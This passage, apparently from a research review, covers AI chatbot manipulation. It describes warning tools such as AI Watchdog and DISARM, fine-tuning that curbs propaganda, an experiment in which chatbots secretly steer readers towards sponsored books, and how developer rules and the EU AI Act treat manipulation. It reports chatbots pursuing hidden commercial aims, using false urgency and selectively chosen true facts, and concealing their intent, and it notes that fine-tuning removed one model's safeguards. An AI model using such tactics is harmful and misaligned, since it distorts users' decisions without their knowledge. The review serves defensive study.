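|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning and written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the immediate warning without a written response reduced compliance significantly. The largest visible effect was on the choice of hotel, where half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning.

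The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Based on the published standard deviations, the 18-point reduction has a margin of error of about 10 points, which means the true effect could be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. The differences among the four kinds of help are even less certain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that writing a response would make the warnings more effective, because stopping to think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. Writing a response had no detectable benefit here, but the 9-point gap between the two warning groups could be due to chance, as could the 6-point gap between immediate warnings and a simple briefing.

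Participants could also click a small flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Overall, 80% of participants never flagged a message, and the median number of flags was zero in every group. When the researchers asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, the groups gave similar answers, close to the middle of a seven-point scale.

The warnings therefore changed people's choices without measurably changing what they reported noticing. Perhaps the bark made people pause long enough to compare the two hotels but didn't convince them that the chatbot was manipulating them. The flags may also be a poor measure of awareness, because clicking them takes effort and earns nothing, and people have little reason to flag a message the dog has just barked at.

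Compliance also varied with the dark pattern. Across all groups, people went along with the chatbot 77% of the time after flattery but 29% of the time when it favoured a brand. In the brand choices, people could compare two named alternatives, while in most of the others they could only accept or decline a suggestion. Showing an alternative beside the chatbot's suggestion might therefore help even when no detector has flagged a problem.

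The classifier's labels matched the script on 92% of turns when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, roughly a third of them came on turns that the researchers had scripted as harmless.

A monitor like this also has to read everything the user writes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it should run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server. They also want independent audits, because a monitor that can change people's choices could just as easily be used to manipulate them.

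### DISARM

DISARM gives people more information than the dog does. Smith and colleagues developed it by interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. The prototype had a panel listing every tactic and hidden incentive so far, but most people ignored it because it was too much to read during a conversation. They preferred short tags beneath individual messages. One participant had felt that the chatbot was pushing but "didn't know how" until the tags showed which tactic it was using.

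The final version has four parts:

- After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply. The user can't skip it.
- A tag appears under every reply that uses a manipulative tactic, describing it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure.
- Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant words, names the tactic, explains how it may affect the reader and discloses the hidden incentive it may serve.
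- A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how many replies used a tactic and what a better assistant would have done.

Smith and colleagues adapted the harmful chatbot for their experiment from the PUPPET study and gave DISARM to about half of the 488 participants.

| Average result | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
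| Rise in confidence in their own rating | 11.15 points | 10.73 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Belief that the advice was biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The 12-point difference in belief shift is large, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The estimated 78% reduction is imprecise because the remaining shift of 3.30 points is uncertain. The data are consistent with a reduction of 60% to 97%.

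DISARM reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than it reduced their intention to follow the advice. People's confidence in their ratings also rose by about the same amount with and without DISARM. A person's confidence after talking to a chatbot is therefore not evidence that the chatbot treated them fairly.

### The labels came from the manipulator

Before each reply in this experiment, the chatbot wrote a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The interface took its labels from that plan, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. This let Smith and colleagues test the disclosures separately from the accuracy of a detector. But a company that wanted its chatbot to push the Summit Fund would probably not supply such a plan.

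The researchers also tried to infer the labels from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.352 to 0.486). Their language-model classifier barely agreed with these labels (kappa 0.010 to 0.106), so the researchers abandoned it.

A better model might improve on that result, but the disagreement between the two people is harder to fix. It might be easier to detect something checkable, such as a false deadline or an undisclosed commission, than to decide whether a sentence appeals to guilt or to social pressure.

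The labels also record what the chatbot intended, which may differ from what a reader would find in the reply. No one in the 12 interviews rejected a tag outright, and several people thought the tags matched what they had already sensed. However, people who see an official-looking tag may look for the tactic it names, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the tag is right.

### How people pushed back

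DISARM doesn't suggest what to do about a manipulative reply. To find out how people responded, Smith and colleagues labelled all 1,927 messages from the participants who had the interface, and identified 16 strategies in five groups. Three labellers agreed well on a sample of 20 conversations (Krippendorff's alpha 0.82). In the table, a positive correlation means that people who used a type of response more often moved further towards the chatbot's aim.

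| Response | Share of messages | Example | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on without resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | 0.28 |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" | −0.13 |
| Showing doubt or emotion | 7.0% | "I am not sure I believe you" | −0.22 |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" | −0.08 |

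People disputed the chatbot's statements roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives, even though the interface repeatedly displayed those motives. They most often disputed its statements by questioning its reasoning or explaining that its advice didn't suit their circumstances or values. They asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of messages, although that would be one of the best ways to expose a false claim.

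The correlations are too weak to show which response works best. People who were already hard to persuade probably pushed back more. The correlation for redirecting the chatbot also disappeared in a second, rank-based analysis. Some of the labels are debatable too. The message "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs" counts as redirecting the chatbot, but it could equally come from someone who has accepted the advice and wants to act on it.

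The researchers didn't label the messages of people without DISARM, so they can't tell how much of the resistance the interface caused. The 40.5% of messages without resistance also includes messages that people sent before the first notice appeared.

Smith and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could help users ask for evidence or another point of view. They also worry that a tool for coping with a manipulative chatbot may become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking. Sometimes the best advice is to leave the conversation, but their experiment couldn't test that advice because participants had to send at least seven messages.

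### Would a general warning work as well?

DISARM gave people a general warning and specific labels, and showed them the chatbot's hidden incentive. The experiment compared all three together with no help, so the general warning may have produced most of the effect.

This affects whether anyone could use DISARM outside a laboratory. If a general warning is enough, the failed classifier is less of an obstacle, because a browser could display the same notice beside every chatbot. But that notice could also make people reject good advice from honest chatbots. If people need the specific labels, these might protect them more selectively, but a usable version would require a classifier that doesn't yet exist.

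A larger experiment could distinguish between these explanations with four groups: no warning, a general notice, DISARM's labels, and the same labels attached to randomly chosen replies. Each group would need both a manipulative chatbot and an honest one. If the random labels worked as well as the real ones, people would be reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content.

AI Watchdog provides weak evidence that general suspicion partly explains why warnings reduce compliance. Its warnings reduced compliance even though about a third of them were mistimed and people reported no greater awareness of dark patterns. But most of the other warnings were right, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

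The cost of general suspicion depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that a warning reduces the influence of good and bad messages equally, and that blocking a point of justified change is as harmful as letting through a point of unjustified change. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, AI Watchdog's classifier caught about 87% of the turns scripted to be manipulative and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others. If q is the share of turns that are manipulative, the warnings do more good than harm only when

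0.87 × q > 0.23 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 21%. In the experiment it was 36%. Most chatbots probably use dark patterns less often than one built to use them, so a defender for everyday use would need far fewer false alarms.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues could check part of this with their existing data. Participants also made choices after ordinary replies, but the compliance rate covers only choices after manipulative ones. If people who saw warnings also turned down more of the ordinary suggestions, some of the 18-point benefit would come from a general reluctance to follow the chatbot.

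Smith and colleagues found that general trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after the researchers revealed the manipulation. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. This added distrust might protect them from the next manipulative chatbot or lead them to ignore an honest one.

Both experiments also measured results within a single session. Someone who has just read several notices about manipulation may guess what the researchers hope to find and keep their rating close to the original. A follow-up a few weeks later would reduce that problem and show whether the 15-point shift in the unprotected group lasted. Daily use would need separate testing, because people may stop noticing the tags and the barking over time.

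## Limiting a dialogue agent's own persuasion

An AI agent that never gives in to pressure can still manipulate the person it is talking to. Persuasion-Balanced Training rewards a model for ending up with the right answer when someone argues with it, but the reward doesn't depend on how the model argues back. A chatbot trained this way could refuse every customer who demands a refund without proof of purchase and still tell the man with £5,000 that the Summit Fund closes on Friday. Its resistance could even make the manipulation worse. When the man says he is afraid of losing his savings, he is putting pressure on the chatbot to change its recommendation, and a chatbot that resists pressure would keep recommending the fund.

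A developer can ban tactics such as false deadlines and appeals to guilt. The developer can also limit hidden aims, for example by forbidding the chatbot to promote a fund without disclosing the commission. A third option is to measure how much conversations change what customers believe or buy, and cap that change. Each limit has a weakness when used alone. A polite chatbot that mentions only the fund's good years might use no banned tactic. A chatbot with no hidden aim can still use persuasion techniques, as nearly all the unprompted replies in *Spontaneous Persuasion* did. A cap on effects would also restrict sound arguments, such as the point about inflation.

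### Training a model not to write propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade* (March 2026), Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt tested a limit on persuasion tactics. They first built two detectors from RoBERTa. One classifies a whole article as propaganda or not, and had an F1 of 0.98 on news articles. The other is a set of six classifiers that each check sentences for one technique: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Their average F1 was 0.82.

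Three experts then labelled 200 articles written by Llama 3.1. The propaganda detector agreed closely with each of them (kappa 0.86 to 0.97). The technique classifiers agreed less closely, and the one for doubt agreed so poorly that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

To test three models, the researchers reduced 1,000 news articles to one-sentence claims. They then asked the models to write a persuasive, propaganda-style article and an ordinary one about each claim.

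| Model | Propaganda requests that produced propaganda | Ordinary articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request for propaganda. Adding an instruction not to produce propaganda above the user's request made no difference to GPT-4o, which still produced it 99% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models' rates.

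The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same claim, one propagandistic and one not. They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the acceptable article and trains the model to imitate it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Persuasion-Balanced Training also uses, learns from both articles. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and comparison in a single loss, the quantity that training reduces:

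loss = −log P(good) − λ × log [r / (1 + r)]

r = odds(good) / odds(bad), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

P is the probability the model gives to an article, averaged over its words, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose P is 0.5 for the acceptable article and 0.6 for the propaganda. The odds are 1 and 1.5, r is 0.67, and the comparison adds 0.92 × λ to the loss. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, r rises to 3.5 and the comparison adds only 0.25 × λ. (The probabilities are invented.)

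The researchers asked each version for propaganda about 250 new claims.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The reduction is large, and the detector may understate it for ORPO. It flagged 14.4% of the ordinary articles that Llama wrote before fine-tuning, so many of the remaining 10% could be false alarms. Human judgments support this. Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing their source, and one classified 49 as non-propaganda and the other all 50.

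However, the two measures rank the methods differently. DPO resulted in slightly fewer techniques per article than SFT but twice as many articles classified as propaganda, so a developer who counted only techniques would rate DPO too highly.

The study didn't measure readers' beliefs, so it didn't show that removing the techniques reduces influence on them. Jose and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Repeating that experiment with the ORPO articles would answer the question. Influence may well fall by less than the technique count, since the fine-tuned model still writes about the same claim, but in a calmer style. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the most persuasive of eight instructions was to focus on facts and evidence.

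The results also don't show whether the fine-tuned model could still write a forceful, honest argument on request. The protection may not last if users can retrain the model. Kowal and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove most of GPT-4o's reluctance to argue for serious harms.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied hidden aims in a shopping task. In two experiments, 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. Of the books each person saw, the software secretly marked a random fifth as sponsored.

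One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these four groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. For the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of those three groups received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For another, the chatbot was also told to hide its intent.

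Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of the books participants named that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
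| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people choosing freely would have picked one about 20% of the time. The persuasive chatbot therefore redirected roughly half of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3% of this group noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

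Participants who saw the warning and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true reduction could be zero or as much as 12 points. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the group without labels took part about three weeks before the group with them.

Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent reduced its influence by much more, about 20 points. To stay inconspicuous, it tailored its descriptions of sponsored books to the reader less often and described the other books more fairly. Even so, this chatbot doubled the chance that people chose a sponsored book, and 85% of them noticed nothing.

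The labels had a weak effect, whereas disclosures in the DISARM experiment cut the belief shift by an estimated 78%. This may be because DISARM also named the tactic in each message and the incentive behind it, while a "Sponsored" label only identifies the product. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The stakes were also lower, since a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as any other.

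Whether the steering harmed anyone depends on whether harm is judged by outcomes or by process. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, but that seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group. These results suggest little harm in outcomes, but a test of process would count the roughly four in ten choices that a hidden aim had changed.

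### What the rules require a developer to measure

The main rules on manipulation by AI differ in whether they restrict the way a model influences people or the results.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It can take a side if a user or developer explicitly asks it to, but not just because it thinks someone wants to hear that side.

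Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that also applies to well-meant manipulation. Under it, the model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. The PUPPET chatbots that secretly steered people towards beneficial beliefs would probably violate this. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec differs little from the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

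The Spec is weaker in the case of the investment chatbot. The company that built the chatbot is the developer, and a developer's instructions outrank the user's. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation in any deployment, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed. But in that version OpenAI promised to be open about the rules behind a model's behaviour only in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and merely encouraged other developers to do the same. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the commitment not to compromise objectivity through hidden system messages likewise concerns ChatGPT.

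OpenAI also justified giving developers broad latitude by arguing that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition is a poor safeguard against hidden steering, because users can't leave over something they haven't noticed.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. Claude may change people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Companies that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests, for example with false urgency. If the Friday deadline were false, it would break this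 rule whether or not the man invested.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that misled a few thousand investors could fall far below this level.

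Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines process and outcome. Its main ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
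- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban, also conditional on significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A regulator need not prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The false Friday deadline might qualify if it led the man to risk all his savings. Steering someone to another $7 novel almost certainly would not, although separate EU consumer law requires traders to disclose paid placement in search results.

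None of the four prescribes a particular experiment. The table lists what a developer would need to measure to show that it complied, or that its model was below the threshold.

| Rule | What it addresses | What a developer would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Process | How often replies are biased, dishonest or manipulative |
| Anthropic's constitution | Process | How often Claude uses illegitimate means of influence |
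| Google DeepMind's threshold | Outcome | How far the model can change beliefs and behaviour, and how severe the harm could be |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Process and outcome | The techniques used, their effect on decisions, and actual or likely harm |

The first two rows call for tests of what Akbulut and colleagues term propensity, and the third calls for tests of efficacy. Their experiments for Google DeepMind measured both and found that propensity predicted efficacy poorly. A developer could therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other.

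Process rules are easier to test, because a developer can check replies without recruiting anyone. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes how OpenAI began measuring compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, using prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts. Outsiders can also measure compliance, as *SpecEval* (2025) did when it audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules, but because the two sets of rules differ, the scores don't show which model is less manipulative.

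Such audits have the same weaknesses as manipulation detectors. They are also poor at detecting hidden aims, which a single reply rarely reveals. An auditor could instead copy the design of the book experiment by randomly changing which product pays a commission and checking whether the chatbot recommends that product more often. This would require access to the chatbot's instructions, but the auditor would not have to judge whether any sentence was manipulative.

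### Evidence and selected facts

One way to avoid manipulation is to forbid the model to persuade at all. OpenAI's first Model Spec came close to this in 2024, with a default that Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Mowshowitz objected that it is good when accurate information changes someone's mind. A reader commenting on the essay preferred a model that avoids persuading where possible and tells the user when it is persuading.

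The argument for letting an agent persuade strongly with evidence is that false beliefs can do harm and evidence can correct them. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A strict cap on belief shift would have ruled out these conversations. A model that argues from evidence also gives people claims they can check, which fits Susser and colleagues' idea of persuasion as offering reasons.

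But a model can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose a good fund makes money in 70% of years and a poor one in 40%, and the man thinks the Summit Fund is equally likely to be either. The chatbot truthfully names three years in which the fund made money. If he assumes that these are three typical years, each one multiplies the odds that the fund is good by 0.7/0.4:

odds = (0.7 / 0.4)³ = 5.4, so the probability is 84%

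In fact, the chatbot searched ten years of results and would have named three profitable years whenever it could find them. A good fund has at least three in ten years 99.8% of the time, and a poor one 83% of the time. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose the years would therefore calculate

odds = 0.998 / 0.833 = 1.2, so the probability is 55%

The same true facts justify a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 34. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the years as independent.) A fact-checker would pass all three statements, and most tactic detectors would flag none of them.

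The book experiment suggests that chatbots rely on unequal treatment. False claims about sponsored books were rare. The two techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues point out that the chatbot chose its techniques in response to each conversation, so these associations don't prove that the techniques caused the choices. A caveat about another book may be true, and the bias then comes from leaving out similar caveats about the sponsored one.

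According to Maginative, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec barred steering users by emphasizing selectively or omitting viewpoints, and Anthropic's constitution counts selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception. Such rules are hard to apply because every useful answer leaves something out. A workable standard might be whether the model omitted a fact that would probably have changed the person's decision, such as the commission or the fund's losing years.

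Developers could test this by measuring people's beliefs after the conversation, showing them the most important omitted facts, and measuring again. If the man's rating rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 43 after he saw all ten years of results, most of the shift would have come from the chatbot's selection of evidence. If it stayed near 58, the evidence would have been a fair sample, however strongly it had persuaded him.
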